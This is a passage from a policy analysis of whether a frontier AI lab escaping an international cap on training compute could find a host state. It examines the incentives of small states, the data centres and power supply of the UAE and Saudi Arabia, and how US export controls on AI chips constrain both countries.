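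The Caymans have thousands of customers and can withstand losing any one of them, but a state that hosts a single departing lab depends on that lab. If the lab fails or a competitor buys it, the state is left with damaged relations with the major powers and a data centre without a tenant.

But the host could ask for much more than a haven's fees. Dharmapala and Hines (2006), an earlier draft of the tax haven paper, sets out the assumptions behind the argument that small states should leave foreign investors untaxed. One is that the investors earn only ordinary returns, or that the state has another way to take a share of anything extra. A lab selling the only model above the cap might earn far more than ordinary returns, and it would have few other places to go. A shrewd host would demand shares in the company, early access to the model and perhaps a seat on the board. The $3 billion in the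 example could then be much too low, though the lab would have to worry that the host would make further demands later.

Tax havens have also had room to compromise. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, pressed havens to share information with foreign tax authorities. By 2004, 33 jurisdictions outside the group had promised to do so and five havens still refused. Those 33 could give up some secrecy, as Switzerland later did with its banks, while keeping their low tax rates. A similar compromise seems harder for a lab's host, because the lab either trains above the cap or doesn't. The host might let in inspectors, but the parties to the agreement would still object to a model trained above the cap.

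### One willing host may be enough

The major powers have tolerated about forty tax havens because each one takes only part of their revenue. They might be much less tolerant of a single state that hosted a lab, depending on what kind of public good the agreement provides.

A global public good benefits every country, including those that do nothing to supply it. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett separates goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states from goods that depend on the states that contribute the least. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends mostly on combined effort, because a small country that keeps burning coal adds little to the total. Eradicating a disease depends on the states that contribute the least, because one country where it still spreads can reinfect the others.

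Like disease eradication, a cap on AI training would depend on every country if a single model above the cap could cause a catastrophe. Other countries' restraint would offer little protection once one lab had trained such a model in a willing state. Heim and colleagues have a similar worry about using data-centre companies to oversee AI. They think the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues more cautiously that governance may need to cover all countries, particularly those whose firms are at the frontier. Most small states are not in that last group today, but one that accepted a departing frontier lab would join it immediately.

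The weakest participant matters only if it can host a lab, so a poor state with no spare electricity could reject the agreement without much effect. The effect of a refusal also depends on the purpose of the cap. If the members mainly want to slow the whole industry, a lab with 35,000 chips in Abu Dhabi would do limited damage, and the agreement would be more like an emissions treaty.

Suppose five non-parties could host the lab, and each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten such states it would be 65 per cent. In practice, the decisions would be linked, because all the governments would hear the same threats and harsh treatment of the first host would frighten the rest. The real chance could therefore be lower than 41 per cent, but it would still be higher than the chance for any one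 state.

A state that is the only willing host has more to gain and more to risk. The lab would pay more because it had nowhere else to go, and the major powers would try harder to stop it because they had only one host to deal with. If Washington and Beijing were acting together, I would guess that their pressure would outweigh the lab's payments, since those payments are limited by its income, while the two powers can threaten the host's whole economy. If they were quarrelling, one of them might quietly prefer the lab to survive.

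### The small state's own interest in restraint

The inequality does not yet include the chance that the lab's model harms the host itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an exchange between scientists from many countries, warns that misuse and malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere. It concludes that all nations have an interest in collaborating on some safety research, even with competitors. A government gives up much less by sharing research than by turning away a lab, so its support for the first is weak evidence that it would do the second.

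Small states also have little control over the AI that other countries build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that matter in AI policy but have no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it reviewed were in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. These governments have to deal with models made by foreign companies they can't license or tax.

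An agreement that restrained American and Chinese labs would give small, wealthy states protection that their own laws can't provide. A host that caused the agreement to collapse would lose that protection, and might have just one lab of its own while every larger country resumed the AI race. Its government could still decide that a lab it can license and tax is a more dependable source of influence than a promise from two superpowers.

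The host's own risk can go into the inequality as another cost:

G > B + p × L + q × D

Suppose an AI disaster would cost the host state $500 billion. If hosting the lab raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.6 percentage points, the expected cost is $3 billion a year, which cancels the whole gain from hosting even without the threat of sanctions. If another state would have taken the lab anyway, hosting might raise the chance by only 0.06 percentage points, at an expected cost of $0.3 billion a year.

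The self-interested argument for refusing a lab is strongest for a state that knows it is the lab's last option. It is weak when several states could host the lab, because each can tell itself that refusing would change nothing. Even the last available host would count only the harm to itself. If a disaster cost the world $100 trillion and the host bore $500 billion of that, the host would be ignoring 99.5 per cent of the damage.

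The argument also depends on the agreement working. A government that suspects the United States or China of secretly training above the cap has less reason to protect the cap by turning away a lab. The government must also believe that the lab is dangerous. The departing lab would arrive with safety tests, well-known researchers and an argument that the cap was a mistake, and a small state might have few experts of its own who could check the lab's claims.

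## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: energy, capital and their limits

The departing lab would probably look to the Gulf first for chips and power. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both building large AI data centres with oil money, and in both countries a few members of the ruling family can make a decision of this size quickly. Neither government has said whether it would take a lab that was avoiding an agreement, so the evidence comes from the data centres they are building with American partners and from what their officials say they want from AI.

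### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi is a plan for up to 5 GW of data centres on a site of 26 square kilometres. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), everything beyond that phase is still only planned.

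The partners expect the first 200 MW to start running before the end of 2026. In late October there was still no confirmation that any of it had, and The National called the first phase's progress unclear. Khazna, which runs most of the UAE's data centres, was more confident in August. Its chief commercial officer says in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that builders enclosed two 100 MW buildings within about a year of the announcement, and that customers will get the capacity in 2026. He has an interest in reassuring customers, but Just Security also cites satellite images that suggest work continued during the war with Iran. Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave a figure of 500 MW by the end of the year, which is probably too optimistic, since the other accounts all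 give 200 MW.

Every 35,000 GB300 chips need 100 MW, so 200 MW would run about 70,000. If the departing lab had all of them, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 94 days, again assuming 16-bit numbers and 35 per cent of top speed. So the UAE could probably host one large training run in 2027. A lab that made one such run a year and kept up its research would need a little over 500 MW, and would have to wait for more of Stargate UAE to open. OpenAI and others also expect to use this capacity, so the government would have to break its promises to them or find capacity for the lab elsewhere.

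The country's older data centres wouldn't help much. They used about 3 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 340 MW. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Gulf data centres mostly did ordinary cloud computing at the end of 2024.

Cost estimates for the campus are also inconsistent. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the 1 GW cluster. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, gives a similar figure for all 5 GW. The figure fits the 1 GW cluster better, because Alexander estimates that one gigawatt costs $10–20 billion or more.

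### Electricity and money

The UAE consumed about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025. A gigawatt of chips running all year would add 5 per cent to that, and the full campus would add a quarter. No country keeps that much capacity idle, so state-backed companies are building more. One $6.1 billion project, due in 2027, combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW day and night. A $980 million gas plant at Al Dhafra will supply another gigawatt specifically to data centres.

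The National argues that the UAE's main advantage is coordination. State-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, while an American developer can wait years for a grid connection. A government with this much control could also move a favoured lab to the front of the queue for power.

Money is even less of a problem. According to Alexander, Gulf sovereign funds manage over $5 trillion. Before the war, the International Monetary Fund expected the UAE to run budget surpluses totalling $158 billion over five years, or about $32 billion a year. OpenAI appears to pay about $13 billion a year for a gigawatt, so the annual surplus would cover more than two gigawatts if the government spent it on nothing else. The war has made that forecast out of date, though high oil prices could leave some Gulf states better off.

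MGX, the AI investment fund that G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala set up, aims for a portfolio of $100 billion. It has pledged tens of billions for data centres in the United States, and it was part of the group that agreed to buy Aligned, one of the largest American operators. These assets would be no use to a lab in Abu Dhabi, and the US government could freeze them.

### G42 as a landlord

A lab that rented from G42 would be renting from a company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a *Wired* feature about him that described years of hacking and surveillance of journalists, activists and political opponents by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a state-controlled company. DarkMatter closed after a scandal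 in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. A lab worried that its host might copy its model weights should take this history seriously.

G42 would also have trouble resisting American pressure. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in it in 2024, and Emirati officials have reportedly promised Washington that American investors will own most of the company. Khazna belongs to G42 and MGX, so it wouldn't give the lab a fully independent alternative.

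Regulation would be a much smaller obstacle. The UAE has held off on strict rules for AI developers, partly for fear of discouraging investment. The lab could register in one of two financial free zones, Abu Dhabi Global Market or the Dubai International Financial Centre. Both are exempt from federal civil and commercial law and have their own English-language courts, and the Abu Dhabi zone applies English common law directly. Each also has its own data protection rules, and since 2023 Dubai's have required companies to tell people when an AI system processes their personal data. Neither zone limits the size of the models a company may train.

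The free zones suit foreign investors because their judges handle shareholder and contract disputes much as a London court would. These courts would help the lab if G42 overcharged it. But federal criminal law still applies in the zones, and the data centre would be outside them. If the government ordered the lab to open its servers on national security grounds, a commercial court in a free zone probably couldn't stop it.

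### Falcon, Jais and K2 Think

The UAE has also trained models of its own. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B. The model has 180 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was roughly

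6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B with nearly four times the computation that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would allow. A cap that strict would restrict the UAE's own research, which gives the government a reason to stay out of such an agreement even if no foreign lab asks to move there. However, the Abu Dhabi institute rented the chips from Amazon, and its later Falcon models have been much smaller.

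Cabral names two other Emirati models: Jais, an Arabic model from G42's subsidiary Core42, and K2 Think, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The university built the first K2 Think, in 2025, by refining an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A version from early 2026 uses the university's own base model. As of 2026, none of the Emirati models is known to compete with the best American or Chinese ones.

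Recent Gulf deals have mostly been about applying existing AI. Just Security cites G42's work on banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander and Aramco's work on industrial AI with IBM as examples. The departing lab would find people in Abu Dhabi who can run a large computing cluster, but few who have trained a model near the frontier, so it would have to bring those people itself.

### Humain's targets and its chips

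Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025 as a subsidiary of its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. The company took over ALLaM, an Arabic language model, and later merged with the AI arm of Aramco, the state oil company. Its plans are mainly for data centres, and its capacity targets are larger than the UAE's. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) lists them as 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034.

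Far less exists. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that Humain launched a cloud service running on Nvidia's B300 chips in September, and that it was also serving customers on AMD chips. The size of these systems is unclear. The only Nvidia deployment for 2026 with a published size is about 6,000 B300s drawing 14 MW, less than 1 per cent of the target for 2027.

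Most of the rest is at an early stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that builders have started on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center*, from August, gives 2028 as the due date for that capacity, while later reports say it will open in phases from the end of 2027. Humain was still looking for a contractor for another site in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

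| Project | Planned size | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | On paper beyond the first phase |
| Stargate UAE (first phase of the campus) | 1 GW | First 200 MW due by the end of 2026 |
| Humain's Nvidia order | 84 MW | First 14 MW due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Oxagon campus | 1.5 GW | 100 MW under construction |
| Humain's Riyadh site | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender |

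The 6,000 chips would still exceed 10²⁴ operations in two to three days, so Saudi Arabia could soon help a lab break a strict cap. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips at least three years.

Humain's most important deal with a frontier developer is with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia, and Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists xAI among Humain's partners. There are no reports that the site is running. The deal suggests that a frontier developer is willing to use chips in Saudi Arabia, but not that one would move there.

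Saudi Arabia is also preparing power connections well ahead of its chips. In November the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), an article on a small technology site. Up to $293 million will pay for chips drawing about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies infers that Humain expects grid connections to become scarcer than chips. A simpler explanation might be that Humain can order substations at any time but needs American permission for advanced chips. Sites with power but no chips would meet only the easier of the departing lab's two needs.

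The loan and the Riyadh contract give a rough idea of what Humain's targets would cost. If $293 million buys enough chips for 25 MW, chips for a gigawatt would cost nearly $12 billion. The Riyadh contract, at an estimated $1 billion for 100 MW, implies another $10 billion per gigawatt for construction. Reaching 3 GW would then cost around $65 billion.

The Public Investment Fund could find that much, but it has many other projects to pay for. The government has already scaled back NEOM, the planned city that includes Oxagon, because of cost overruns and low oil prices. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to rely less on shareholders' money, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

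Humain also wants customers to commit before it builds, so that it can borrow against their contracts. Its first international customer at Oxagon is Nebius, a Dutch cloud company that has tentatively agreed to take up to 50 MW. If the Netherlands joined the international agreement on AI, Nebius might have to leave a campus that also housed a banned lab, which would worry Humain's lenders. The UAE has more money per citizen and depends less on outside tenants, so it could probably absorb such losses more easily.

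### Data embassies

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, CST (2025), published for comment a draft Global AI Hub Law that appears well suited to a lab in this position. It would allow data embassies on Saudi soil, similar to Estonia's in Luxembourg. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* compares them to ordinary embassies because they would count as part of the foreign country's territory, but questions how practical they would be.

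The draft offers three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign state would keep its own data and run the centre itself. In an extended hub, a foreign company would host data and services under the law of a foreign state. That state would have to guarantee that the company obeyed the relevant laws and followed good security practice. Both kinds would need an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In a virtual hub, a service provider could choose which country's law governs the content its customers keep there, such as software, data and video.

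The departing lab would struggle to use any of these. Its home state belongs to the agreement, so it is very unlikely to sign a treaty to help the lab or to vouch for its conduct. Another state outside the agreement could act as sponsor, perhaps Switzerland if the lab had registered there, but the major powers could then blame and pressure a second government. A virtual hub might not need a sponsor, but the choice of law covers customers' content, which probably would not include the lab's own training run, let alone the chips.

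Besides storage, the draft would let foreign governments and companies develop advanced technology there "for peaceful purposes", according to a summary by the law firm Al Tamimi (Mondaq, 2025). The lab would say its training is peaceful, but the members of the agreement would dispute this.

Saudi Arabia would also keep some freedom to change its mind. The draft contains wording on protecting the kingdom's security and sovereignty, according to Reed Smith (2025), another law firm. A hub's privileges would last for an agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub. A hub with 200 MW of chips could complete one training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 120 days, but not two.

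Bloomberg suggested in 2025, according to EnterpriseAM, that data embassies might let the United States control computing power in Saudi Arabia and keep it from China. But an American data embassy would operate under American law, which the departing lab wants to escape.

For now this is hypothetical. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a law firm's guide, stated in May 2026 that the draft hub law had not become law. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) lists new Saudi AI policies and consultations, but not the hub law. The law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, so the government could bring it in quickly if it wanted a particular tenant.

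### Building under fire

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain.

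Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked one Amazon data centre because the centre had helped American intelligence. Khazna says all its own data centres kept running throughout. A lab that had quarrelled with the American government and rented from an Emirati company such as Khazna might therefore be a less attractive target. But it would still be next to an American air base, and it could hardly rely on the Americans to defend it.

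The Emirati government has reacted by redesigning the campus. According to Reuters, the 5 GW will probably be spread over several sites, some of them underground, with air defences and backup power. Officials are considering putting facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Spreading the chips out would make it harder for Iran to destroy them all, but would make them less useful for one very large training run. Every site would also need its own grid connection and cooling.

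The war has also weakened the business case. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing in Just Security, start from the pre-war average of about 22 months to connect 100 MW in the UAE. They assume that the war delays construction by six months, raises construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 per cent, and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the capital invested, or $150 million for a $30 billion cluster. Under these assumptions, which they consider relatively conservative, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

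That comparison matters to Microsoft or Amazon, which could build in Texas instead. The departing lab could not train above the cap there, so it might accept a lower return. The $150 million is little more than 1 per cent of what a gigawatt costs each year. The delay would be a bigger problem, because the lab has only a year's notice. Another six months could leave it idle while it paid its staff and debts.

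Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute and the consultancy McLarty Associates, sees no reason for the war to stop construction. He told EnterpriseAM that Ukraine has shown how to expand computing infrastructure under constant attack. The comparison is imperfect, because Ukraine also moved important government data to foreign clouds in 2022, and a lab can't move a gigawatt of chips that way. But construction figures support his view, as the Middle East has roughly 1 GW of data-centre capacity, another 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW planned.

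Soliman expects data centre construction to continue because the Gulf is making itself part of America's computing network, and because American cloud companies and Gulf states have come to depend on each other. If he is right, the Gulf would have plenty of data centres, but their owners would have a lot to lose by renting to a departing lab that Washington wanted to shut down.

### Researchers from abroad

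One workforce report estimated that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with over 50 per cent in Singapore and Saudi Arabia, and nearly 70 per cent in the United States. These shares don't show that Saudi Arabia has more specialists than the UAE. The Emirati figure is low partly because the country has succeeded in attracting foreigners, but most of them presumably have somewhere else to go. Just Security compares the UAE with Israel, where many technology workers have asked to relocate because of its recent wars. Over 90 per cent of Israel's AI talent was educated there, and local people have helped to fill the gaps, but the UAE has far fewer local people who could do the same.

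The departing lab would bring its own researchers, so the supply of local graduates would matter less than whether its staff would move their families within range of Iranian missiles. Some researchers could live in Singapore and use the chips remotely. The lab would still need engineers on site to replace failed parts, but they are easier to hire than people who can train a frontier model.

### What the two governments want

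Both governments want AI to replace some of their income from oil. Emirati strategists told CSIS that they want AI to provide 20 per cent of the non-oil economy by 2031. Saudi Arabia hopes to use its cheap power to sell compute abroad. The departing lab would pay rent, but OpenAI or Nebius would do the same without causing a crisis with Washington. The lab would therefore have to offer more than an ordinary tenant, such as a large share of its profits.

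American protection matters more, at least to the UAE. In May, its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said, "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). He was speaking to an American audience he wanted to please, but the UAE has also paid for this choice. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion.

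Outside AI, the UAE hedges between the United States and China. China is its largest trading partner, and G42's investments in Chinese companies reportedly passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. These ties would normally let the UAE turn to China if it fell out with the United States. They would help much less if the two countries had led the agreement together, because hosting the lab would then offend both.

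The war has made American protection look less dependable. Data centres were among Iran's first targets, although some observers had thought in 2025 that Gulf investment in American AI would give Washington a lasting reason to defend the region. The UAE may conclude that it needs American air defences even more, or that the United States has brought it more danger than safety.

Concern for status could also lead the UAE either to host a lab or to turn it away. Cabral quotes Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, describing the campus as "something that no one has the audacity to dream of". A frontier lab based in Abu Dhabi would be more impressive still. But in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), the government's head of cyber security says the country aims to be "the world's most trusted digital hub". The UAE would find it hard to keep that reputation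 while sheltering a lab that most large economies had banned.

The strongest reason to take the lab is fear of depending on other countries' AI. Al Olama expects the industry to consolidate until there are only "a few predominant models in the world". A foreign official told CSIS that Sheikh Tahnoun believes AI will soon be able to do any job a person can. This is a second-hand account from one source, but a leader who believed that would badly want to control such a system, and might see the departing lab as his only chance to get one.

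Gulf states have safer ways to reduce this dependence, which don't put their chip supply at risk but also don't give them full control of a frontier model. MGX has backed a Paris data centre built around the French developer Mistral, and Humain has agreed to work with Mistral on AI for Saudi Arabia. Gulf funds also own stakes in American labs. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed another set of agreements in Abu Dhabi this autumn.

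Saudi Arabia seems less interested in training frontier models. Even before the war, its officials had begun to emphasise applications instead. But the Gulf states have no joint AI policy and partly compete with each other, so Riyadh might become more interested if it thought Abu Dhabi was about to get the lab.

Both governments would probably refuse the lab as long as they expected American chips and protection to continue. Emirati leaders were already frustrated with Washington in early summer 2026, when promised chips were late and Iranian missiles were landing. If they decided that Washington would neither supply nor defend them, they would have much less to lose by accepting the lab.

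## How the United States has set terms for chips in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia need American permission to import advanced AI chips. Since 2023, Washington has asked in return for a break with Chinese suppliers, investment in the United States and better security at data centres. It is not known to have asked either state to limit what anyone trains. Current chip policy was made for other purposes, but it is the best available evidence of what a Gulf government will give up to keep receiving chips.

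### The licence requirement and the break with Huawei

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied mainly to China. Over the next year the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) saw Chinese companies getting restricted technology through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which extended the licence requirement to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and many other states. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 countries in the country groups the rule covered.

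Under the rule, a Gulf company that wanted chips now had to persuade the US government that the chips wouldn't end up serving China. The rule placed no direct requirements on the two Gulf governments.

G42's use of Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, weakened its case for chip licences. It gave up both in 2024, according to *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that year in return for a minority stake and a board seat. As a result, G42 used less Chinese hardware and an American company had a say in how it was run, both of which benefited Washington. G42 got capital and a better case for licences, but it had to wait until late 2025 for approval to buy a large number of chips itself.

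The investment is well documented, but the break with China is much harder for outsiders to verify because the figures for scrapped hardware come from G42 itself.

If the United States threatened the UAE's chip supply over a lab, the Huawei episode would be the closest precedent. It suggests that the UAE will choose American chips when forced to choose. But G42 was giving up a supplier it could replace. A lab offering the UAE its own frontier model would be harder to replace, so the government might resist for longer.

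### A quota that nobody enforced

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. A group of American allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Dozens of other countries, including the UAE, would each have had a cap on the total processing performance that companies there could import.

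A company in a middle-group country could have avoided the country's cap by becoming a "validated end user". It would have had to improve its compliance programme and reconsider its business with embargoed countries, but it could then have bought more than six times the chip performance that the cap allowed for the whole country. The rule also controlled the export of unpublished weights for certain advanced models.

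Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the older licence requirement for most of the Middle East stayed in place. The UAE therefore went back to asking for chips case by case.

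At the same time, BIS published guidance relevant to any host. It warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, so a Gulf state that lost American chips and turned to Chinese ones might find that Washington considered those illegal too. BIS also warned that it could add a foreign company to the Entity List for training a model for a Chinese company if the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS was therefore already prepared to punish companies for what they trained, but only when the customer came from an embargoed country.

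The abandoned rule would have suited an AI agreement better than most of what came later. It limited the computing power in a country almost regardless of who owned it, and it covered model weights as well as chips. However, a country below its cap could still have used all its chips for a single training run.

### Chips in return for investment

Later in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI. Press reports at the time said the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies building data centres there. The UAE would match those data centres with investment in the United States.

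G42's reported share, a fifth of 500,000 chips a year, would be 100,000 chips annually. If one year's share were all GB300s, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of Grok 4's, in about 66 days, on the same assumptions as before. American companies would control the other 400,000, so those chips would be much less useful to the departing lab.

The United States issued the first licences in October 2025. They reportedly covered American companies' projects in the UAE rather than G42's, and came after the UAE had planned matching investment. In November, the United States approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, with security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of its reported yearly share.

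The investment is the easiest of these conditions to verify, because the money has to arrive in the United States. The approvals also required the two companies to protect the chips and report on them, but there appears to be no public record of inspections, so outsiders can't tell how well either company has complied.

G42 got its first large approval just over two years after the October 2023 rule, even though its government was cooperating and investing heavily in America. The departing lab would have only one year before the cap took effect, and a host applying on its behalf could expect a refusal. The lab would have to rely on chips already in the Gulf or ordered for another purpose.

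### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS gave the UAE much better export terms in a Federal Register rule titled *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. It added the UAE to Country Group A:5, which consists largely of close American allies and gets the widest exemptions from licensing. BIS's reasons included the UAE's help in the war with Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own controls on sensitive goods.

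BIS still requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to the UAE, except when the buyer is one it has approved by name or as a government agency (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects some press coverage suggesting that the whole country was exempt. Both the final recipient and everyone who will use the chips must be on the list of approved entities, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check both before they ship.

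| Buyer in the UAE | Position under the July rule |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed, no end date |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed, no end date |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
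| Everyone else | Licence needed |

The approval for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned companies or contractors. A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

BIS issued the rule without a public comment period, as export control law allows, and it took effect the day BIS first made it public. BIS could presumably remove a name from the list just as quickly.

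A departing lab registered in Abu Dhabi would be in the last row of the table. If it had been one of the eight American companies, it would presumably lose that status, because BIS approved the eight as companies headquartered in the United States. Anthropic isn't one of them.

Saudi Arabia received no comparable exemption. It remains in a group of countries where every buyer needs a licence, so Humain has to apply for chips that G42 can currently import without one. This gives Washington more direct leverage over Humain than over G42, though G42's exemption has an end date.

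### Becoming a US company

Under the July rule, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. BIS did not explain what that means. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language in a rule and didn't know how seriously to take it.

The companies might only need to incorporate in an American state, or Washington might expect them to move their headquarters or sell a majority of their shares to American investors. EnterpriseAM also suggests a compromise in which G42 would put its most sensitive business under American control, with a separate board.

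The condition about nationality appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule, not in the regulation. Under the regulation, the companies' status expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. So even if G42 met every definition of an American company, it would probably still need BIS to give notice before the deadline.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies but didn't name any buyers. G42 will say only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all requirements.

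June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the present status rather than restructure the company. She thinks the vagueness will last as long as the United States sees commercial benefits and no evidence of risk. Core42 is expanding in America anyway. It raised $550 million from HSBC in June and is enlarging a New York data centre from 18 to 60 MW.

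A sale would damage one of G42's main products. The company sells what it calls sovereign AI, which lets governments in the Middle East and Africa run AI on G42's computers while keeping legal control of their data. American companies have to hand over data under an American warrant, even if they store it abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this pitch.

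Washington's motive is unclear. It may want a way to back out if American technology reaches China, or something to trade for more of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged to invest. It may also want a stake in G42, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel. Companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoun have business ties with the Trump family, which makes the motive even harder to judge. The UAE has some bargaining power, because Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake both own part of G42 and want it to keep receiving chips.

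The outcome matters to the departing lab because an American G42 would have to obey a US order to evict it, whereas an Emirati G42 could refuse. Once the Emirati company's exemption expired, Washington could deny it new chips, but the ones it already had would keep working. The condition might therefore keep rogue labs out of Abu Dhabi better than any chip licence, though that was probably not its purpose.

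### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that restricted companies had rented capacity in places such as Southeast Asia.

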